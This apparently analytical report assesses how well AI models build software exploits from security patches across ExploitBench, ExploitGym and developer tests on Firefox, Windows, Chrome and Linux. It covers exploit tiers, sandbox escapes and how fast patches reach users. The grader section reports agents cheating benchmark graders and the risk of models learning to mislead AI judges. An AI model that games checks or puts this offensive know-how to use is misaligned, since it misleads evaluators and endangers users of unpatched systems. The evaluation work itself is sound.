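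The type of flaw mattered a lot for the public models. They got furthest with flaws that made V8 mistake one type of data for another when handling WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in web pages. None of them built a primitive from a flaw in the compiler. Lee and Brumley think that the type of flaw largely stops mattering once a model is strong enough. Mythos Preview's successes include six WebAssembly flaws and three from the compiler group, but the evidence for their view is thin because the other nine are in a historical group that the breakdown doesn't sort by type.

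#### Coaching and other tools

In one of two other test conditions, the program coached the model by reminding it to submit its work, warning it when three-quarters of its turns were gone, and urging it to continue if it stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini's count fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs early. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 flaws instead of 18. Across the coached and uncoached runs, it did so on 21 different flaws, according to Cheng and colleagues.

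The other condition tested only GPT-5.5, running in Codex, its vendor's own agent software. GPT-5.5 reached code execution on one flaw, for $17.80. In the main condition, it had captured every flag for that flaw except code execution, so Codex helped it with the last step. Codex also cut the average cost per run from $51 to $10.

Other accounts of GPT-5.5's results don't quite match the paper. Cheng and colleagues say the public leaderboard listed it as achieving code execution on two flaws. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, says GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the flaws. In the paper's tables, it escaped the sandbox on only one or two of the 41. With coaching or Codex, it gained control *inside* the sandbox on close to half, so Bugcrowd probably confused the two tiers.

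It's also unclear who ran the Claude tests. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic supplied credits for its models and had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The scan for cheating covered 615 of the 1,107 reported runs in the main condition. The five models from other companies account for exactly 615 runs, so the scan may have left out Mythos Preview. Its scores still come from the same randomised checks, which are difficult to fake, but outside confirmation matters most for its result because it is so far ahead of the rest.

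#### Reasoning or budget?

Lee and Brumley blame the stalls on the models' reasoning rather than the 300-turn limit. If the limit had been the problem, they argue, most failed runs would have used all 300 turns, but the runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview also reached code execution within the same limit, so the tasks were possible. The other models' timing fits this explanation. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 had used between 155 and 172 turns on average when they built a primitive inside the sandbox, which left them well over 100 to get out.

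They also make a weaker argument that a larger budget would not have helped, citing a roughly tenfold rise in turns from each step to the next. Such a rise would make a 300-turn limit a serious obstacle, and their own figures don't show one: Mythos Preview took 63 turns on average to reach the patched code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to gain control outside it. Stopping early also doesn't prove that a model has run out of ideas, since GPT-5.5 got further on many flaws with coaching.

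In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its roughly 15 successes in the first half-hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours. More time seems to help mainly models that can already solve the tasks.

### Does the test still separate the leading models?

On Lee and Brumley's leaderboard on 18 May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags out of 16 in its better condition, and GPT-5.5 with Codex averaged 5.51. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that many older hacking tests hardly distinguished the two models because both scored close to the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym still showed a large gap between them.

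By September, a model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that score for the company's new model of the same name, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The test can still rank models below Astra, but no later model can score higher.

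These percentages are not comparable with the leaderboard averages from May. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard averages the share of flags a model earns per run. OpenAI instead combines the flags from five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any attempt reaches code execution. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code in at least one of its five attempts at each of the 41 tasks.

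Generality Labs' port of Lee and Brumley's test uses newer, hardened copies of the tasks. By default, it treats a missing or broken grade as an error instead of a zero, so that technical failures don't count as lack of ability.

OpenAI suspected that Astra's exposure to old flaws had inflated its score, so it built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The highest possible score is unknown because some of the flaws may not allow code execution. The set separates these two models well, but it is internal to OpenAI, which published no scores on it for other companies' models. ExploitGym allows wider comparisons and is far from saturated. OpenAI lists scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus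 5.

OpenAI says that the 300-turn limit lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer set, and that the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The limit therefore roughly halved Sol's score. But 11.5% is still far below Astra's 39.0%, so most of the gap between the two models must come from something else.

### Program graders and model judges

ExploitBench uses only programs for grading, while ExploitGym uses a program and AI agents that act as judges. The agent being tested first has to capture a secret that it can obtain only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have, and the program checks the secret. The judges then read the record of the attempt and decide whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Lee and Brumley describe ExploitGym as a pass/fail test measured by a model judge, which omits the program's check of the secret.

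The judges' decisions have a large effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, of which the judges counted 157 as successes, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which they counted 120. This widens the gap between the models from 16 tasks to 37. In nearly all the rejected cases, the agent had got in some other way, often through a different flaw.

Lee and Brumley argue that a model acting as judge brings its own biases and errors to the grading, and may give different verdicts on the same attempt even at settings meant to remove randomness. Their own grader always gives the same result for the same submission and random seed, usually within seconds. Consistency matters more if developers use the scores to train models, since inconsistent scores make it harder for a model to learn what worked. They also want an agent to demonstrate a primitive, because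 it can easily claim to have one when it doesn't.

But a program checks only what its writers thought of. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents and found that frontier models, given only the task description, could cheat the graders of 323 of them (16%). *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post about a test on website flaws, describes an agent running GPT-4o that kept passing a fairly complex task. The agent was supposed to make a website contact an outside server, but it contacted the server itself. After the team blocked this shortcut, which affected three tasks, agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

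ExploitBench's own weak point is that its checks don't always establish which flaw the agent used. The differential test covers only the triggering tier. The checks for control and code execution run on the old build, and an agent can pass them with any flaw in that build. Lee and Brumley nevertheless say that their checks tie scores to the intended flaw by design, with no need for a judge to confirm it. An agent has used a different flaw at least once. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw in one task, then recalled another V8 flaw and reached code execution through that. The assigned flaw was exploitable, since Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for it, using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex.

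Running the finished exploit on the fixed build would catch some of these cases, because an exploit that still works there doesn't need the assigned flaw. If it stops working, the result is harder to interpret, because exploits often depend on a program's exact layout and even an unrelated change can break them.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's script engine. Its program grader runs each PoC on the old version, the patched version and the latest version. OpenAI found that this did not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough, so it added an agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the PoC from working.

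Wang and colleagues tested their judges against human experts. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 59 attempts that had captured a secret and labelled whether each one used the assigned flaw. They left out one attempt that neither could decide on. Of the other 58 attempts, 30 had used the assigned flaw and 28 had not. A judge running GPT-5.5 in Codex matched the human label on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code matched on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

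In the main tests, both judges scored each attempt and humans settled any disagreement. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 attempts (94%). But Claude was the only judge in the tests that Anthropic ran, including those on Mythos Preview. If Claude wrongly accepted two in every 28 exploits of an unrelated flaw, as in the expert check, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would include about five mistakes. Two errors are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 24%. Even then, Mythos Preview would have about 136 real successes, still more than GPT-5.5's 120.

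The judges seem good enough at identifying which flaw an exploit used, at least while agents have no reason to mislead them. If developers trained models on the judges' verdicts, a model might learn to write records that persuade the judge. A program can determine whether the agent gained control, but it has to be designed for the target. Lee and Brumley's check for code execution relies on details of V8 and rejects some working exploits, such as those that finish by launching an existing program. They concede that ExploitGym's test, which requires agents to capture a secret, is better for measuring how many flaws allow any kind of code execution.

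## A test on recent Firefox and Windows patches

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to build exploits from recent patches for Firefox and the Windows kernel. Their study comes close to the test needed for the proxy argument, because both targets are well defended and the model had to gain control to pass. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, exploited eight of the 18 Firefox flaws and eight of the 21 Windows flaws, all within hours. Firefox and Windows patches usually take days or weeks to reach most users.

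### Firefox

All 18 patches fixed flaws in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's script engine. Fifteen came out in Firefox 148 in February 2026 and three in Firefox 149 in March. Xiao and colleagues chose the engine because attacks on browsers most often start there. They chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates by itself and users only have to restart it. If attackers can build exploits before Firefox users have the fix, they can probably do the same for most other software.

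The models worked without internet access, using a command line and a text editor. They had the source patch, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two builds of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release that included it. These builds run the engine without the rest of the browser. Each attempt could use up to three million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

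Six models made three attempts at each flaw, and a PoC counted if it crashed the old build but not the new one. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview had its first PoC after about 12 minutes and its thirteenth within 40, but the last took about three hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, Opus 4.8 had its first PoC after eight minutes. SecurityWeek used that figure as a heading, but the time to a first PoC is a poor measure of ability if the weaker model can be faster.

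To test exploitation, the team gave the model the fastest successful PoC for each flaw as the starting point for three new attempts. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that scripts shouldn't be able to reach, and it had to fail on the patched build. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws. The first took just under an hour, including the time for the PoC, and the last took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the remaining two models none.

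Opus 4.8 was not far behind on crashes, but it turned only two of its 11 PoCs into exploits, while Mythos Preview turned eight of 14. The pattern was the same on CyberBinGym and ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's 44% success rate on Firefox matches its rate for code execution on ExploitBench, although ExploitBench also required it to escape the engine sandbox.

#### What three attempts at each stage do to the score

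Counting the best of three attempts raises the score, and splitting the job into two stages raises it further. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of producing a PoC for a flaw and a 50% chance of then turning it into an exploit. It would succeed 25% of the time with one attempt at the whole job, and about 77% of the time with three attempts at each stage.

This is reasonable for measuring what an attacker could do, because an attacker who has both versions of the program can check which PoCs work, keep the best one and try again. But no single attempt had to go all the way from the patch to an exploit. The time of just under an hour is also the sum of the fastest PoC attempt and the fastest exploit attempt, so a typical attempt would take longer, and the attacker also has to pay for the failed ones.

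Xiao and colleagues measured reliability only for PoCs. They gave three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. The 14-to-11 count therefore understates Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 on crashes, because Opus 4.8 succeeded on most of its 11 flaws in only some of its attempts.

#### Which flaws the models hit

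A PoC that crashes only the old build could have used a flaw other than the intended one, because the two builds are a whole release apart. Firefox 148 contains 15 of the 18 fixes, so an input that used any of those 15 flaws could crash the old build but not the new one. Xiao and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such a PoC must have hit the intended flaw. The models probably targeted the flaw whose patch they had, and the team checked the exploits for duplicates with a language model and by hand. The PoC counts could still include a few PoCs that used the wrong flaw.

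The choice of flaws may also have favoured Claude. The test's tools and grader come from a collaboration with Mozilla in which, Anthropic reports, Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. *Firefox 147*, which describes the test that Anthropic built from that work, dates the fixes to Firefox 148. Claude may therefore have already found some of the 15 flaws from that release, but Xiao and colleagues don't state how many. Claude would presumably find these flaws easier to trigger than others, because an earlier Claude model had discovered them by triggering them. This would matter less for the exploits, because Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit the flaws it had found, succeeding only twice in several hundred attempts.

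### Windows

The 21 Windows flaws were all in the kernel, and Microsoft fixed them in January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. Each lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues chose this type of flaw because a program can check whether an exploit worked by comparing which user it runs as before and after the attack.

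The models had the compiled files, the advisory and the aids described earlier, but no source code. They worked on a live virtual machine running the exact vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025, as a user with few rights and no network access. The team set the machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which made it easier to tell when an input had triggered the flaw. On an ordinary machine, some of these inputs might have had no visible effect.

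The grader recompiled each submission from source and ran it on a fresh machine. It used a new random value for each run so that the exploit could not simply print the expected answer. A language model then read the record of the attempt, inspected the exploit and ran it again to rule out cheating and confirm that the attack began with the assigned flaw. ExploitGym also combines a program's check with a model's judgement.

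Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 18 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 for 13 each. Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first and finished all 18 within six hours, for a total of about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. Its success rate was slightly higher than on Firefox (86% against 78%), even though compiled code is harder to read. But on Windows the models were given the advisory and a list of the changed functions, and their PoCs did not have to leave a patched version unaffected, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the missing source code held them back.

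Only Mythos Preview completed any exploits, gaining full control through eight of the flaws at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built primitives for reading and writing the kernel's memory and found the kernel's location, but it could not combine them into an exploit. It scored zero, though a graded scale like ExploitBench's would have given it credit for those primitives.

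The study calls these eight exploits full chains because each combines several primitives. But they cross only the last of the four barriers, and an attacker would first need some way to run code on the machine.

#### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's advisories include its estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely", and Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those 14. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers and may need to change them as models like Mythos Preview become widely available.

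The 13 PoCs are weak evidence for this because the ratings estimate the likelihood of exploitation, not of crashes. The study mentions only one exploit in this group, for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

Its other figures are better evidence. Mythos Preview produced 18 PoCs, so only five were for the seven flaws outside this group. The model had to trigger a flaw to exploit it. If the team therefore counted a PoC for every flaw that the model exploited, at most five of the eight exploits came from those seven flaws, and at least three came from flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. An organisation that installs patches in order of these ratings would have left some exploitable flaws until last.

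### Hours against days

Mythos Preview produced all 18 Windows PoCs "within six hours", which must be the time for the slowest flaw, with the model working on all of them in parallel. The quickest PoC took 31 minutes, so producing 18 in a row would have taken more than nine hours. The 12 hours for the Firefox exploits appears to be the same kind of figure.

Press reports disagree about how long the Windows exploits took. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview produced all eight within 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* says the longest took about 5.7 hours. Axios may have used the time for the slowest PoC, which would match the study's figure of six hours. The table uses 18 hours, but the comparison with the patch gap has the same result with either figure.

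| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| PoCs by Mythos Preview | 14, the last after about 3 hours | 18, all within 6 hours |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8, the last after about 12 hours | 8, all within 18 hours |
| PoCs and exploits by Opus 4.8 | 11 and 2 | 15 and 0 |
| Patch gap cited in the study | Median of 19 days until the release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, 11 days to a forced restart |

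#### The Firefox patch gap

Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had its first Firefox exploit within an hour of Mozilla issuing the patch, 18 days before the repaired version came out. They calculated this timeline using only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. They measured how long the model took and counted that time from the day of the patch. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result as something that had actually happened.

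An attacker on that day would have been in a worse position than the model. They would have had to notice that one of the many changes in Mozilla's public repository was a security fix, whereas the model was given the right change and its severity rating. The rating seems to have come from a bug report that outsiders couldn't read. The second build came from the finished release, which did not exist yet, so the attacker would also have had to compile the repaired code.

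None of this would take a capable attacker 18 days. Even if it added several days, the attacker would still have an exploit well before most users had the fix. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should shorten the gap, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours. "Within an hour" exaggerates the speed of a real attack, but the conclusion that an attacker could have an exploit ready before the release is sound.

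#### The Windows patch gap

The Windows comparison is more realistic. Microsoft publishes most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, releasing the compiled files and the advisories on the same day, and the models received only what an attacker could have had then. The team had reconstructed the code and listed the changes in advance. This took about two hours for all the files, and adding that time makes little difference.

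The study uses Windows Autopatch as its reference for how fast patches spread. This Microsoft service installs updates across an organisation's computers and is probably faster than most alternatives. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices and forces a restart on day 11. These figures suggest that many devices would still have been vulnerable when Mythos Preview finished the last of its eight exploits. They don't support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that it would have finished all eight before any device had received the patch, because a service that reaches 90% of devices by day seven may reach some of them on day one.

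#### Who could do this, and at what price

The study concludes more broadly that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialised expertise. The price is about right, since the 21 Windows flaws came from two months of updates, and one month's share of the $15,700 would be about $8,000, for about four exploits. But those four would come from around ten flaws, all of one type, and some might take much longer than an afternoon.

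The claim about expertise is untested because no novice took part. Security researchers chose the flaws, built the test machines, prepared the reconstructed code and wrote the graders. The study also has no human results on the same flaws for comparison, only the dates of older attacks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

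They also write that the only remaining constraint is a few thousand dollars and access to a model. Access was a serious constraint in June, because Mythos Preview was not publicly available and Anthropic's public models exploited no Windows flaws, even with their safeguards off. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which is at least as strong on several exploit tests, but the public version will not write PoCs. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around such refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI adds further safeguards, but a determined attacker can try many times.

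Anthropic chose the flaws, tested only its own models and graded the results. The study therefore needs outside support, particularly for the claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead. ExploitBench and ExploitGym provide some, since other teams designed them and they show the same lead, but Anthropic ran the Claude models on those too.

### Later tests, June to December 2026

Anthropic's next models improved on Mythos Preview only gradually. In its system card for Mythos 5, which came out the day after the study, Anthropic rates the model far above Opus 4.8 at exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In July, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that the cheaper Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. That test used open-source software and required the model to find the flaws itself.

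In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on several tests, including ExploitGym and the earlier Firefox test. The Firefox test supplies 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found, so it covers only the work that comes after a PoC. These results suggest that the gap between crashing a program and exploiting it persisted in newer Claude models, but they don't measure how quickly a model can work from a new patch.

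#### Recent Chrome flaws

OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench, a set of recent V8 flaws, is the later test most like the June study. OpenAI took the flaws from 13 stable releases of Chrome and tested for code execution in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. The official releases are closer to what people use than the standalone engine in Anthropic's Firefox test.

Astra's 39.0% on this set can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's eight of 18. A score of 39.0% equals 7.8 of the 20 flaws, so it must either average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain. If the grader gave credit for those attempts, the score partly measures Astra's ability to attack flaws that no patch had revealed.

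OpenAI also used SRE-Bench to test how well models understand programs without their source code, a skill that the Windows part of the June study required. The benchmark uses 262 compiled programs built from 19 private ones, so the models cannot have seen the originals. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Within four attempts, they solved 99.2% and 68.7%. The tasks test reverse engineering rather than exploitation, but the results suggest that withholding source code protects defenders less than it used to.

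#### A much larger Linux test

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra tuned for security work, which the company initially offered only to approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws in OpenAI's tests and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same tools. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous security version.

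GPT-6 Cyber exploited 55% of the flaws it reproduced. Of the flaws that Mythos Preview could use to cause a crash, it exploited 57% in Firefox and 44% in Windows. These similar rates don't mean that the models are equally good, since the targets were different and Linux's source code is public. The 55% also leaves out any flaws that GPT-6 Cyber tried and failed to reproduce, so it isn't a success rate for the whole test.

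The advantage of the Linux test is its size. With only 18 Firefox flaws, a lead of eight exploits to two could be partly luck. The Linux lead of 948 to 166 is too large for that explanation and leaves little doubt that GPT-6 Cyber is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at this kind of work. As in the June study, though, the developer tested its own models.

#### Tests by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have tested the newer models on broader tasks that don't separately measure the ability to build exploits from patches. The security company Irregular ran Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges require finding a new flaw and others can be solved with a known one (an n-day), so these totals don't give a separate success rate for n-days.

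The difficulty labels don't help much either, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could break into an entire simulated company network with strong security controls. The testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how often the models could turn a given patch into an exploit.

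OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its level for models that can exploit zero-days in many hardened systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rating for the newer model. For the original Astra, OpenAI supported the rating with n-day scores and also had experts supervise attacks on software whose flaws nobody had pointed out to the model. A high score on patched flaws alone would not have met OpenAI's definition.

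## One stage of an attack compared with a full chain

Almost every n-day test described so far gives the agent one flaw and requires it to get past one barrier, or at most two. An attack through a web page may have to get past all four. People in the field use the word "chain" loosely, so whether the tests involve chains depends on the definition.

### What counts as a chain

An agent can chain primitives that all come from one flaw, as Mythos Preview did in the Windows exploits it built from patches. It can also combine several flaws to cross a single barrier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly a dozen Linux exploits in which the model combined two, three or four flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. In one of these, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, the second let the exploit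 read an important data structure, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released. None of the three flaws would have been enough alone, and together they crossed only the kernel barrier.

A chain across barriers is harder to build because each exploit has to leave the attacker somewhere the next one can start. A renderer exploit has to leave the renderer running with the attacker's code inside it, and the next exploit has to work with the renderer's few permissions. An exploit that works from an ordinary user's account may not work there. The chain is also less reliable than the individual exploits. If each of three exploits works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 51% of the time.

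Researchers' labels don't reliably distinguish one stage of an attack from a full chain. Xiao and colleagues call their Windows exploits full chains, though each crosses only one barrier. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench as a test of "complete end-to-end exploits", although it ends with control of what would be a single browser tab.

### What the published tests require

Some tests stop before a complete exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, in which agents have to build one of five primitives in real Linux and Windows kernels. The grader inspects the kernel's memory to check that the agent has changed exactly what it was told to change in that run. Other tests go on to code execution or full control of the machine, but with very different defences in place:

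| Test | Target and defences | What the agent must achieve | Barriers crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues' kernel test | Linux with a memory-error detector | A crash | None |
| KEX-bench | Real Linux and Windows kernels | A primitive | None completely |
| CyberBinGym | Ordinary programs without the full set of protections | Access to a protected secret | None of the four |
| ExploitGym | Ordinary programs, V8 alone, or the Linux kernel, with the main defences off by default | Code execution with forbidden privileges | Engine or kernel, depending on the task |
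| Firefox tests by Anthropic | Firefox's script engine without the browser's process sandbox | Access to a protected file | Engine |
| ExploitBench | V8 alone, with its sandbox and other defences on | Code execution | Engine and engine sandbox |
| Windows test by Anthropic | Windows Server 2025 | Full control from an ordinary account | Kernel |
| OpenAI's recent Chrome flaws | V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux | Code execution | At least the engine and its sandbox |

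None of these tests requires the agent to chain supplied flaws from two different layers. ExploitBench and OpenAI's Chrome test come closest, because an agent with an ordinary engine flaw also needs a way out of the engine sandbox. The task doesn't supply one, so the agent has to find or remember one.

ExploitGym's judges accept an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw, which suits a test of whether that flaw is exploitable. A test of a full chain would need a different rule, because the agent would have to use several flaws and the grader would have to decide which were allowed.

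Carlini and colleagues ran one n-day exercise that allowed several flaws per exploit. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to gain full control through each, adding other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first instruction. The success rate isn't comparable with the others in this report, because the model chose its own tasks. The two exploits the team describes in detail also need a special networking permission that ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines. However, the team states elsewhere that all its exploits ran on fully hardened systems.

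### ExploitGym with defences off and on

ExploitGym is the best source on how much the defences matter, because its designers ran the same models with and without them. The original version, from May 2026, contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the main test, each model had one two-hour attempt at each flaw, starting from a PoC.

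The attacker's position differs between the three groups. In the first, the agent attacks a program running with few rights and has to make it launch a helper that can read a secret. In the second, it attacks V8 as a standalone program. Wang and colleagues removed convenience functions from V8 that would have let a script read the secret without an exploit. In the third, the agent starts inside a restricted process on a Linux virtual machine and has to escape it through the kernel.

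The defences also differ. For ordinary programs, they are randomised addresses and the hidden values that reveal an overwritten stack. For V8, they are randomised addresses and the engine sandbox. For Linux, they are a randomised kernel location and a restriction that keeps ordinary users away from some of the kernel's more exposed features. The team switched these off for the main test, then switched them on and reran only the tasks that each model had solved:

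| Model and setting | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, defences off | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4, defences on | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The other four models had 38 successes between them with the defences off and none with them on. The rerun therefore gives no evidence that these models could exploit any real flaws on a normally protected system, although the main results alone would suggest that they could exploit a few.

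The defences also affect how the two leading models compare. With them off, Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5, and with them on, it had more than twice as many. Nearly all the change comes from ordinary programs and V8, where GPT-5.5 kept only 13 of its 98 successes. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead under both settings, so a single total doesn't describe both models well. The main comparison also wasn't quite equal, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

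#### How much of the fall the defences explain

The defences probably account for less of the fall than the table suggests, because Mythos Preview might not have solved all 157 tasks a second time even with the defences still off. As with CyberBinGym's hardened programs, nobody knows how many it would have solved again. If it would have repeated only half of its successes, 45 should be compared with about 78 rather than 157.

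The rerun also left out the 741 tasks that Mythos Preview had failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and the model might have solved a few of the tasks on another attempt, even with the defences on. So 45 is best read as a minimum for a full test with the defences on. Including those tasks would still be unlikely to close the gap, since the team describes specific exploits that the defences blocked.

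Mythos Preview produced most of the surviving V8 exploits, with 17 of its 38 surviving. Wang and colleagues report that agents escaped the engine sandbox with techniques that were already public. These escapes are the closest ExploitGym comes to an attack chain across barriers, and the agent had to know or find a second weakness that the task hadn't supplied.

#### The same model on different tests

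Two tests that both leave the defences on can still differ in other ways. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) to run its own code. On ExploitGym with the defences on, it did so with 17 of 185 (9%). ExploitBench supplies the patch, counts the best of three runs and takes its flaws from a collection of known V8 exploits. ExploitGym includes many flaws that an automated tool found by making V8 crash, and some of them may not be exploitable.

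Later models show similar differences. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) on the older Firefox test and in 222 of 410 runs (54%) on ExploitBench. It scored 30.4% on ExploitGym. The Firefox test is easiest partly because it leaves out the process sandbox and other defences. The model can also choose the most useful of the 50 groups of crashes, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of the successes.

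Even ExploitGym has changed since May. The current version has 869 tasks and keeps the agent offline throughout. OpenAI replaced the time limit with a token cap, while Anthropic reports results for two and six hours. Anthropic also had each model judge its own exploits. Astra's score of 42.4% is far above Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 successes), but the rule changes account for some of the difference.

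In describing these later runs, the two companies don't say whether the defences were on, but the benchmark leaves them off by default. If Astra scored its 42.4% with the defences off, and turning them on left it with the same share of its successes as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview kept, it would score between 7% and 12%. It would probably do better, since it reached code execution on every flaw in ExploitBench with V8's defences on, but the 42.4% isn't enough to work out its actual score with the defences on.

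### What a test with several flaws would need

A researcher could build an n-day test that covers a whole chain by giving the agent patches for flaws in different layers and one machine on which all of those flaws are still exploitable. This is much harder than collecting the same number of single-flaw tasks.

#### Flaws that exist at the same time

Each flaw is present in a range of versions, from the first that contains it to the last before the fix. A build contains all the flaws in a chain only if it falls within every flaw's range. If the ranges have no version in common, no such build exists.

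Consider an invented browser with three known flaws in each of its first three barriers:

| Barrier | Flaws and the versions that contain them |
|---|---|
| Engine | A: 100–103, B: 106–110, C: 112–118 |
| Engine sandbox | D: 102–107, E: 109–113, F: 117–120 |
| Process sandbox | G: 98–101, H: 104–109, I: 114–117 |

Of the 27 ways to pick one flaw from each row, only three combinations ever appeared in the same version. B, D and H are all in versions 106 and 107, B, E and H are all in version 109, and C, F and I are all in version 117. A and D are both in versions 102 and 103, but G was gone by then and H hadn't appeared yet.

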